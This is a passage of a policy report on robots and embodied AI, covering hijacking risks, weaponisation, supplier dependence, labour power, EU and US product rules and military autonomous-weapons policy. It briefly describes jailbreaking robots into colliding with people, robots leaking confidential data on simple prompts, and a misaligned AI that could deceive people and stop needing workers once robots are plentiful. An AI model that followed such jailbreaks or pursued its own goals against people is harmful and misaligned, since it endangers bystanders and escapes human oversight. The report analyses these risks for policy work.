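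This was a demonstration by researchers, not an attack on robots in use, and Bluetooth's short range limits how far an infection could spread. If each infected robot meets and infects an average of 0.5 others, an outbreak that starts with one robot will reach only about two in total before it dies out. If robots become more common and the average rises to 1.5, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of robots to infect. A flaw that is nearly harmless when robots are rare can therefore become serious when they are common, even if the software stays the same.

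Attackers may not need a software flaw. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which commercial robots disclosed confidential information in response to simple prompts. They also warn that jailbreaking, or using carefully worded requests to get around a model's safeguards, could lead robots to deliberately collide with people. Vermeer and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious instructions from malicious code. A security team could check all of a robot's code and still miss this kind of attack.

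Connected vehicles had similar problems before they could drive themselves. In 2015, two researchers remotely took control of a Jeep with a driver inside, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. This supports the amplifier view, at least for the break-in, because the weakness was in ordinary connected software. Autonomy adds the ability to direct many vehicles after the break-in without a driver in each one.

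### Batteries, floods and different machines

A hijacked robot still needs power and repairs. For example, an electric robotaxi with a range of 350 kilometres and an average speed of 35 km/h would stop after ten hours unless someone charged it. Waymo relies on depot staff to charge and maintain its cars, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026). If those workers realised that someone had hijacked the cars, they could stop charging them.

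Terrain also limits what hijacked robots could do. Floodwater swept away the empty Waymo car that prompted the April recall, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Hijacking the car would not improve its ability to handle floods. Humanoids have similar trouble with everyday obstacles, and IFR lists reliable handling of objects among the abilities they still lack.

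Differences between machines also protect against the largest attacks. To coordinate cars, drones, trains and humanoids, an attacker would probably have to break into several companies and learn several sets of commands. General AI may weaken this protection. The RACAS system was able to control three very different robots, though only on easy tasks.

Vehicles within a single company's fleet vary much less. The November recalls covered all 4,488 Waymo vehicles. One recall was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, so a police officer might have trouble stopping even a robotaxi that nobody had hijacked. In Texas, Tesla Mag counted 1,302 Tesla vehicles and 1,297 from Waymo, so an attacker who broke into either company's systems could reach about half of their combined fleet.

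A long robot insurgency is much less plausible than a single brief attack because it would need places to recharge, spare parts, and people or machines to do repairs. A fleet could block roads for two hours without any of these. More robots would allow a larger brief attack, but they would still need people to maintain them unless other robots could do that work.

### Turning civilian machines into weapons

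So far, people who wanted to turn civilian robots into weapons have mostly bought them. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from commercial camera drones in Iraq about a decade ago, and the FPV drones used in Ukraine descend from hobby racing drones. In 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to carry the explosive that killed a gunman. People controlled these machines remotely, so none of the conversions required advanced AI.

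An attacker who buys robots can usually get only a limited number and may leave a record of the purchase. Hijacking could provide more robots and make the attacker harder to identify, but it is much less proven. A rule that dealt only with hijacking would miss most of the cases that have already happened.

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot manufacturers pledged not to add weapons to their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. The pledge doesn't bind other companies, and a manufacturer has little control over what a buyer attaches to a robot after delivery. In 2024, the Chinese military displayed a robot dog carrying a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. The robot resembled a Unitree model, although Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the Chinese military.

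Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could ban civilian robots from carrying weapons. This would give police and prosecutors a way to act against buyers, which the pledge doesn't. But neither measure deals with robots that are dangerous without a weapon. A two-tonne car can kill someone at ordinary city speed, and it has to reach that speed to be useful as a taxi.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

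A manufacturer can already send updates to its robots, so it may not need to hack them. Vermeer and colleagues worry that if Chinese companies supply most of the robots in the United States, the Chinese government could use them for spying or sabotage. They recommend building up American manufacturing, securing supply chains and taking a larger part in setting international standards.

China already has a strong position in robotics. IFR reports that Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and bought 55% of them from Chinese manufacturers. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes robotics as central to the government's economic plan for 2026 to 2030. Neither fact shows that anyone has tampered with exported robots, and installation figures for Chinese factories are weak evidence of who supplies the robots in other countries.

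A foreign company that can change a robotaxi's driving software is usually a greater security concern than one that builds the vehicle, although a carmaker can also supply connected electronics. Tesla Mag estimates that the Chinese carmaker Geely built 423 of the Waymo vehicles registered in Texas, but Waymo adds its own driving system. In Manchester, by contrast, China's Pony.ai plans to supply the driving technology while Verne manages the fleet and Uber finds the passengers, according to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

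Even an honest supplier can create a security risk. Anyone close enough to the robots, including China's rivals, could have exploited the Unitree flaws. Buying from a friendly country makes sabotage less likely but doesn't guarantee careful programming. Independent security tests would help with accidental flaws from any supplier. They are less reliable against sabotage, because a supplier could pass the test and send out a hostile update a year later.

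Even without sabotage, dependence can also cause trouble. If a country's hospitals and warehouses relied on one foreign supplier, that supplier could withhold spare parts or security fixes during a dispute. Governments therefore have a reason to keep alternatives available, and this applies as much to China's dependence on foreign suppliers as to America's on Chinese ones.

### Robots and the power of labour

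The longer-run concern is that robots could make powerful people less dependent on others, even if nobody hijacks a robot. Powerful people have always needed other people's cooperation, and those people can ask for something in return. Factory owners need workers, who can strike. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers' refusal to obey orders has sometimes stopped a coup. If robots could do enough of this work, the people who owned or controlled them would have less reason to consider anyone else's wishes.

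Perlo and colleagues expect robots to raise the returns to owners and make employers less dependent on workers. Consumers could then depend on the owners for goods and services. A wealthy person might buy a fleet of humanoids while others have to rent them, so the gap between them could keep growing. Perlo and colleagues also suggest that this concentration of power could eventually make a coup easier.

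Software can displace office workers, but growing food, building houses and repairing power lines require physical work. Without robots, the cooperation of the many people who do this work would still be essential. Perlo and colleagues therefore think embodied AI would worsen the concentration of power more than software alone could.

Earlier automation didn't end the need for workers. It moved people into jobs where they had a comparative advantage, meaning the work they did best relative to machines. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge this history but think robots with AGI could automate all physical labour. Even if people kept some jobs, their bargaining power could fall. If a robot costs $2 an hour and does a job as well as a person, an employer has little reason to pay the person more than $2.

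A stronger reply for the near future is that robots depend on workers. Robotaxis need people to charge and repair them, and many humanoids need remote operators. Automation may even give some workers more power, because a strike by the staff of a large depot could stop hundreds of taxis rather than the one a striking driver stops. But a small group is also easier for an owner to replace or buy off than a whole profession, and the company may eventually automate the depot too.

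A third reply is that people can have political power without being economically necessary, since retired people vote and courts protect those who can't work. Norway gets a lot of money from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and has remained a democracy. Robots could also be widely owned, or governments could tax their owners and share the proceeds. But these protections depend partly on governments needing public support. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that countries should settle how to share the benefits before robots weaken workers' bargaining power.

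The argument also applies to an AI with goals of its own. Today, such a system would need people to run power stations, make computer chips and replace broken servers, so harming humanity would threaten its survival. With enough capable robots, it might no longer need people. This is a distant prospect. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so even if Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million humanoids proved correct, there would be about one for every 2,900 workers.

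An AI wouldn't need to replace every worker, only those who kept its computers, electricity supply and robot factories running. Nobody knows how many robots that would take, partly because a chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers with workers of their own. An AI could also pay or deceive people into doing some of the work. It would then need fewer robots, but it would depend on people who might stop.

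## Which civilian rules apply to a robot, and which to the model inside it?

Suppose four companies use the same general-purpose AI model to build a browsing agent, a factory arm, a home humanoid and a driverless car. In both the European Union (EU) and the United States, the model's developer has nearly the same duties whichever product uses it, and each manufacturer's duties would hardly change if it switched to another model. Manufacturers are therefore mostly responsible for preventing injuries, even if they know little about how the model works.

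### Duties of the model's developer

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates general-purpose models separately from "AI systems", the products that companies build with them. Developers of the most advanced models have four special duties, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must test for systemic risks (roughly, harms on a very large scale), reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The drafters of a code of practice for these developers assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

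The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", so the arm's manufacturer can ignore it. The code does refer to robots indirectly, in an appendix that lists the ability to control physical systems among the capabilities a developer should consider when looking for risks. The Act's preamble has similar wording. The four risks that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A developer might consider robots when assessing loss of control, but it has no specific duty to find out whether its model would pour boiling water on someone's hand.

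Many robot models are also too small for these duties to apply. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10^23 calculations, roughly a fortieth of the EU threshold. A model that outputs only movements may not count as general-purpose, because the Commission's criteria include the ability to generate language, images or video. A robot company that fine-tunes a larger model doesn't usually take over the original developer's duties unless the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

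California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 calculations. Its definition of AI includes systems that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so it doesn't exclude robots. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a model acting without meaningful oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A shared fault that made thousands of humanoid robots fall over would be an accident, so it might not count as a catastrophic risk, however many people it hurt.

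SB 53's incident-reporting rules are broader in one respect, because developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. But the law doesn't define when a mistake becomes a loss of control. If a humanoid robot scalds a child because the model missed the child's hand in a camera image, the developer could argue that the model was only inaccurate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach closely but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois lawmakers have taken up similar legislation.

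The leading developers' own safety frameworks cover robots even less. In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's thresholds covered weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, while Google DeepMind's list also included harmful manipulation. None had a threshold for controlling robots. Anthropic and Google do test their models on robots, but a model could go from failing to pick up a cup to running a household without triggering a requirement for stronger safeguards.

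### The browsing agent

In most cases, a browsing agent can be sold in the EU or the United States without an outside safety test. In the EU, its provider must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and has further duties if the agent is intended for a use the AI Act lists as high-risk. The list includes screening job applicants but not booking holidays.

That list also covers some AI that has no body but can cause physical harm, such as software that serves as a safety component in water or electricity supply. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* notes that the high-risk duties will apply to traffic-management systems from 2 December 2027. But the duties depend on what the provider intends the system to do. An ordinary coding agent is not intended to run a waterworks, so if it gained access to one, only the rules for the underlying model would have required anyone to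 consider the danger.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about what an agent can do. But an agent does not need federal approval before its release.

### The factory arm

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. A robot arm's manufacturer must look for hazards in both intended use and foreseeable misuse, remove them where possible, protect people from those that remain, and warn users about any risk that is left. The regulation doesn't require a separate test of the model or its training data, but an error in the control software must not create a hazardous situation, and the arm must stay within its "defined task and movement space".

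Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. Outside assessment is required for a short list that includes car lifts, cartridge-powered nail guns, and machine-learning systems that have "self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function. The outside assessor looks only at the safety system. If the model chooses which box to pick up, and an ordinary laser scanner stops the arm when someone approaches, nobody outside the company has to examine the model.

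The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025), a standards blog, points out that the phrase might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or might also cover systems that finished learning beforehand. Most AI in machinery finished learning before sale. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer could use a neural network to detect people and avoid the compulsory outside assessment as long as the network no longer changes. That would be strange, since learned controllers are hard to certify whether or not they are still learning.

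The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects how the AI Act applies. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if both the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs outside assessment because of risks to health or safety. A narrow reading of the phrase would therefore exempt the network from the Act's high-risk requirements as well.

The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act also define "safety component" differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is a separately sold part, including software, that performs a safety function and isn't needed for the machine to work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act's definition to include AI whose failure would endanger people, even if its purpose is automation or convenience. A model that moves a robot's arm could therefore be a safety component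 under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. It still wouldn't be high-risk under the AI Act unless outside assessment were compulsory.

Before the Omnibus took effect in July 2026, the manufacturer of a robot arm with high-risk AI faced having to comply with both laws in full. Perlo and colleagues had called the overlap "confusing and tangled". The Omnibus leaves the Machinery Regulation as the main law for such AI. EUROGIP, a French body that deals with workplace risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should need one assessment instead of two. It says the aim is to reorganise the duties without eliminating them, but that the result depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

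Those rules have to apply by 2 August 2028, more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists what they must reflect, including the AI Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list omits Article 25 of the AI Act, which obliges a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs.

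The omission matters because the arm's manufacturer is responsible for a model it didn't build. The manufacturer can still get general documentation from the developer under the rules for general-purpose models, but this may not be enough to investigate why the arm reached towards a worker. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports similar concerns from a summit in Singapore about responsibility for robots being spread among AI developers, manufacturers, chip suppliers and platform companies. A manufacturer can ask for better access in its contract, though a small robotics firm may have little bargaining power with a large AI company.

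Manufacturers usually show that a machine is safe by following standards. The main ones for factory robots are the two parts of ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. One part covers the robot and the other covers the workplace application, including the gripper, the fence and the surrounding equipment. The 2025 edition is more detailed than earlier ones about how reliable safety functions must be, and it includes guidance on robots that share space with people. This guidance limits how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body, such as 65 newtons for the face, about the weight of 6.6 kilograms. These limits protect a worker from the force of a robot's arm but don't prevent harm if the arm puts a corrosive chemical in the wrong tank.

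In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates the employer that uses a robot arm, not the manufacturer. It has no standard for robots, so it relies on rules about guarding machines and shutting off power during repairs, and on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but OSHA can use such standards as evidence that a hazard was well known. Buying a certified arm isn't enough to meet the general duty, because a safe arm may become dangerous when someone attaches a knife to it.

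### The home humanoid

The home humanoid has the least settled legal position of the four. The Machinery Regulation excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" that come under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. A dishwashing humanoid with Wi-Fi could plausibly fit this description. The Commission's guide to the previous machinery law describes household appliances as equipment for jobs such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and companies advertise humanoids for these jobs too.

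If regulators accepted this reading, the humanoid would mainly come under the radio-equipment rules, which generally let manufacturers assess physical safety themselves. It probably wouldn't be high-risk under the AI Act, because under the Omnibus, outside assessment of a product's radio interference alone doesn't make its AI high-risk. The humanoid might then get less outside scrutiny than a car lift, even though it can walk, climb stairs and lift a pan of hot oil. Regulators could reasonably object that a robot capable of so many jobs is more than an appliance, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

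If the humanoid does count as machinery, several requirements fit it poorly:

- It must be stable enough not to fall or move uncontrollably, which is hard to guarantee for a two-legged robot. The Machinery Regulation allows for requirements that current technology can't fully meet, but the manufacturer must come as close as possible.
- Its emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, which may rule out simply cutting the power. The text allows a stop to trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could kneel first.
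- It must stay within its defined task. This is a useful limit for an arm that stacks boxes, but "help around the house" rules out very little.
- Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a remote supervisory function and must not operate when that function is off. Nobody may want to supervise a humanoid while it does the laundry, and letting the manufacturer's staff watch through its cameras would raise privacy problems.

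ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, was written with homes in mind. It covers robots that fetch things, help people move, or carry people. Designers have to consider the risks from collisions, falls and batteries, as well as harm from wrong autonomous decisions. That could include a robot bringing the wrong medicine, even if it hits nothing. But the standard predates language-model robots and doesn't offer a way to test whether a model will make sensible choices in thousands of different kitchens.

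ISO is also developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, and expects to publish it in 2028. It should fill the gap in the factory standards by setting requirements for balance, falls and safe stopping. It would not cover humanoids in homes. Their manufacturers could still use its fall tests, though a living room with a crawling baby needs stricter limits than a warehouse with trained staff.

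The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) would be the main federal regulator for a home humanoid. It doesn't approve ordinary consumer products before sale and has no mandatory standard for humanoids. A company must generally tell the CPSC within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the agency can seek a recall. This system works best when the same problem shows up in several accidents, and the first few thousand humanoids may not have had enough accidents for that.

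China has moved faster to organise standards specifically for humanoids. Its industry ministry set up a technical committee for humanoids and embodied AI in late 2025, and in early 2026 the committee presented a plan for a system of standards, from components and computing to complete robots, safety and ethics. The plan mostly lists subjects that need standards, and most Chinese technical standards are voluntary unless a law or regulator makes them compulsory. Shanghai organisations also issued non-binding guidelines in 2024 asking manufacturers to ensure that humanoids don't threaten human safety or dignity.

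An executive at the Chinese robot maker Galbot told the Singapore summit that the Chinese government's priority is large-scale deployment, according to MLex. Galbot benefits from that policy, so it isn't a neutral source. But rapid deployment is compatible with detailed standards, because common tests and interchangeable parts help manufacturers grow as well as making robots safer. It's too early to tell whether China's humanoid standards will strictly limit what the robots can do in homes.

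### The driverless car

The Machinery Regulation excludes cars, which have their own EU approval system. Before a manufacturer can sell a driverless car, a national authority must approve the vehicle type. Since 2022, EU approval rules for fully driverless vehicles have required the manufacturer to show how the car handles normal traffic, emergencies and its own failures. The authority checks this evidence and can run its own tests. The car is the only one of the four products for which the EU clearly requires an outside body to examine how well the machine makes decisions.

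The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to cars directly, but the Commission has to take them into account when it updates vehicle law. This gave the EU a precedent for leaving AI in a dangerous machine mostly to the machine's own regulator, and the Omnibus has now created a similar arrangement for machinery.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and none includes a driving test for software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls, and it requires reports of certain crashes. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, which allowed California to bar Waymo from freeways. An American company can therefore put driving software on the road with less federal checking beforehand than a European authority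 requires, but it may lose its state permit if the cars perform badly.

### After a software update

Suppose the developer releases a new version of the model, and all four companies install it overnight.

| Product | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing agent | The model's developer reviews systemic risks if they may have changed | No federal approval; California requires a new report for a substantially modified frontier model |
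| Factory arm | The manufacturer must keep the arm compliant, and may need the outside assessor again if a certified safety function changes | The employer must keep the workplace safe |
| Home humanoid | As for the arm, if it counts as machinery | No approval, but the company must report a dangerous defect |
| Driverless car | The manufacturer must have the approval extended if the update affects approved features | No federal approval, but an update that fixes a safety defect counts as a recall |

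Cars have the most developed rules for updates. Under United Nations regulations that the EU applies, a carmaker must have a system for tracking software versions and checking whether each change affects the vehicle's approval. In the United States, NHTSA can use recalls, an old legal tool, for remote updates, as Waymo's recalls show, but the agency often gets involved only after cars have made mistakes on the road.

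Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to machinery takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change qualifies only if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires either new guards that involve altering the safety controls or extra measures for stability or strength.

Suppose a factory owner replaces the arm's planning model with a cheaper one, and the new model sometimes confuses two chemical containers. This is a serious hazard, but a guard wouldn't fix it and the arm is as stable as before. The change may therefore not be a substantial modification. In that case the owner wouldn't become the manufacturer, but would still have an employer's duty to protect workers. The definition of a substantial modification is written for hazards that a fence or a heavier base can control, but a model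 can make dangerous decisions that neither would prevent.

People who modify their own robots at home have even fewer duties, because a non-professional who makes a substantial modification for personal use doesn't become the manufacturer. Someone who connects a humanoid to a general model in the cloud, as Isola expects people to do, has none of the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation. But the original manufacturer must design the robot so that connecting a remote device doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. It can limit speed and force whichever model controls the robot, but it can't test the robot with every model customers might choose. It may decide that blocking outside models is safest, though that would make the robot less useful.

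The Machinery Regulation makes software updates easier to investigate. A machine must record changes to its software, and logs of safety software versions must cover five years. Autonomous machines must also keep data on decisions by software-based safety systems for a year. These safety logs exist only to show regulators that the machine complies, so an injured person has no right to them under the Regulation.

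### Compensation after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people another way to get evidence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone who sues with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Victims don't have to show that the company was careless, and if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one when it appears likely.

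The Directive largely removes the distinction between robots and software for the harms it covers, which include injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Someone burned by the humanoid can make a claim, and so can someone whose family photos the browsing agent deletes. But if the agent sends money to the wrong account, the Directive doesn't cover the purely financial loss. Calo described a similar distinction in American law, but the Directive's depends on the kind of loss rather than whether the product has a body.

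A manufacturer can be liable for a bad update or for failing to provide a necessary safety update. A model's developer can also be liable if the model was a defective component, as can someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control. The Directive takes its definition of substantial modification from the relevant safety law where there is one, so the narrow definition for machinery appears to apply here too. The factory owner who installed the cheaper planner might then avoid liability as a manufacturer, leaving an injured worker to rely on national employment and negligence law.

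### Defining a robot in law

These rules divide robots mainly by where people use them. A Fair Observer opinion article complains that a delivery robot, a warehouse machine and a care robot may all have different rules even though they raise similar safety questions. Some division is sensible, since cars need rules about roads and factory arms don't. The division becomes a problem when one machine fits several categories, such as a humanoid that works in a warehouse one month and a home the next.

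The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) offers lawmakers a different set of definitions, which classify robots separately by body and by level of autonomy. The body categories cover robots that handle objects, move around or do both, and can be as specific as "bipedal". The think tank leaves out cars, drones and anything that propels itself through water, because it expects lawmakers to regulate them separately.

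Its autonomy levels depend on how much of the planning the software does. A robot that stocks shelves is non-autonomous if a person has programmed or is remotely directing every movement. It has low autonomy if a person has specified the sequence of actions but the robot adjusts its reach to each box. It has high autonomy if its software determines which boxes to open and in what order.

The Foundation treats autonomy as a property of the control software, so a robot's level can change after an update. A classification made only when the robot leaves the factory could therefore become outdated. Lawmakers could write a rule for robots running highly autonomous software, for robots capable of running it, or for the software alone.

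A rule for robots "capable of running" such software could be hard to limit. The Foundation acknowledges that a robot could get its planning from the cloud. If Isola is right, almost any connected robot could qualify, even a cheap arm with a tiny computer. A rule based on the software actually in use would be more precise, but inspectors would have to know which model was controlling the robot at the time.

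The classification also leaves out weight, speed and force. A knee-high toy and an 80-kilogram humanoid could both be bipedal robots with highly autonomous software, so a law that used only those definitions would treat them the same. To reserve the strictest tests for machines that can seriously hurt someone, lawmakers would have to add physical limits, such as a maximum weight or speed.

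## Do military rules cover robots, software or both?

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI that serves only military purposes, so armed robots come under different rules. Those rules apply to weapons, so they cover a robot if it is armed and software if it is part of a weapon. They mostly leave out unarmed robots, cyber tools and programs that recommend targets to an officer.

### Directive 3000.09

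The United States has one of the most detailed public policies on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, first issued it in 2012. The department's revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January.

The Directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more human input. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track and rank those targets, time the shot and steer itself on the final approach.

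Under these definitions, a Ukrainian drone that finishes its flight after losing its radio link is semi-autonomous, because a person picked its target tank. A drone that searches an area for any tank is autonomous, because a type of tank doesn't count as a specific group. The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify, because operators chose the gas station and software reportedly chose what to hit there. A lawyer could argue that the propane tanks at one station are a specific group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

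The label matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops use them. The officials check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the weapon will operate only within the intended time and area, and that its design accounts for the risk to anyone who isn't a target. Before troops use the weapon, the officials also need test results showing that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

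Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, nor do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

The Directive deals with software changes more directly than the EU's machinery rules. A weapon needs another review if new algorithms, targets or surroundings take it substantially outside its earlier approval. Under the EU rules, a factory owner who switches a robot arm to a cheaper planning model may not need a new assessment.

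The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons is less strict about human control than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't either. Both call for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could mean approving every shot or just choosing the area and time and leaving the rest to the weapon.

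The Directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, and anything that isn't a weapon system. A drone that searched for electrical substations and bombed them would need the senior review, but a program that broke into the same substations and switched them off would not, even if it chose them itself and a hospital lost power in both cases. Cyber operations have their own approval procedures, many of them secret. The Directive wouldn't cover an unarmed robot that drove itself into a village and found targets for artillery.

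Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also noted that the Directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

### Trump's order to rewrite the Directive

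On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it sets no minimum level of human control. It also requires a yearly review of the Directive, so the definitions could change often.

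People disagree about how much the rules need to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions rather than taking a new approach. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticises the Directive for having no specific testing protocols for AI. That is partly right, because the 2023 text sets no pass mark, but it does require rigorous tests of AI under realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy.

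The executive branch can rewrite a directive without asking Congress, while legislation would be harder to undo. In July, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The Pentagon is also creating a separate institution for robots. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a concept, because Hegseth's memo orders only a pathway to the command by October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The project's leaders set near-term deadlines two months after Hegseth proposed the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines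 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate bill would set up a similar command with its own budget line and careers.

This is the closest the United States has come to the robotics agency Calo proposed, but the command's job would be to get robots to troops quickly, not to regulate them.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the talks define these weapons by function rather than appearance. A 2025 draft from the expert group described them as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. The parts don't have to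 be in one machine, so a drone and a distant server could together qualify.

Most supporters of new rules want to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and all those that target people directly. It has proposed limits on the others, covering the kinds of target, how long and how widely a weapon may search, and its use near civilians. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position and would also ban any autonomous weapon that people can't meaningfully control.

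The ICRC's proposal and the American Directive treat the same systems quite differently.

| System | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a tank an operator picked | Covered, but no senior review | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles under supervision | Covered, but no senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | Senior review, twice | Allowed within limits |
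| Drone that searches an area for soldiers | Senior review, twice | Banned |
| Unarmed robot that scouts for targets | Excluded | Not a weapon |
| Headquarters software that recommends targets | Probably excluded | Not an autonomous weapon |

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a Review Conference, held every five years. The expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it would be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty protocol based on those elements.

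Early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons countries can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

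The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. American officials have long argued that the existing laws of war are enough. Those laws apply to autonomous weapons and require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The ICRC responds that a commander can't easily comply if nobody can predict what the weapon will hit.

China has backed a ban on autonomous weapons in principle, but defines them narrowly. Its 2022 proposal listed five features of unacceptable weapons, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they keep learning in ways people don't expect. If a weapon had to have all five to be illegal, an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

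Most other countries want a treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that 163 states supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, although it is one of the heaviest users of these weapons. Ukraine may expect that a treaty would still allow drones that attack vehicles.

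Decisions under the Convention need consensus, so one government can block a treaty that 163 want. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as countries did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. That would produce a treaty sooner, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban and might not join this one.

### An officer with twenty seconds

Decision-support systems are military software that recommends targets or actions for a person to decide on. Directive 3000.09 covers software that ranks targets inside a missile launcher, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the same program runs on a headquarters computer and only sends a list to an officer, it is probably not a weapon system, so the Directive wouldn't apply. The UN definition also excludes it because a person has to approve each attack.

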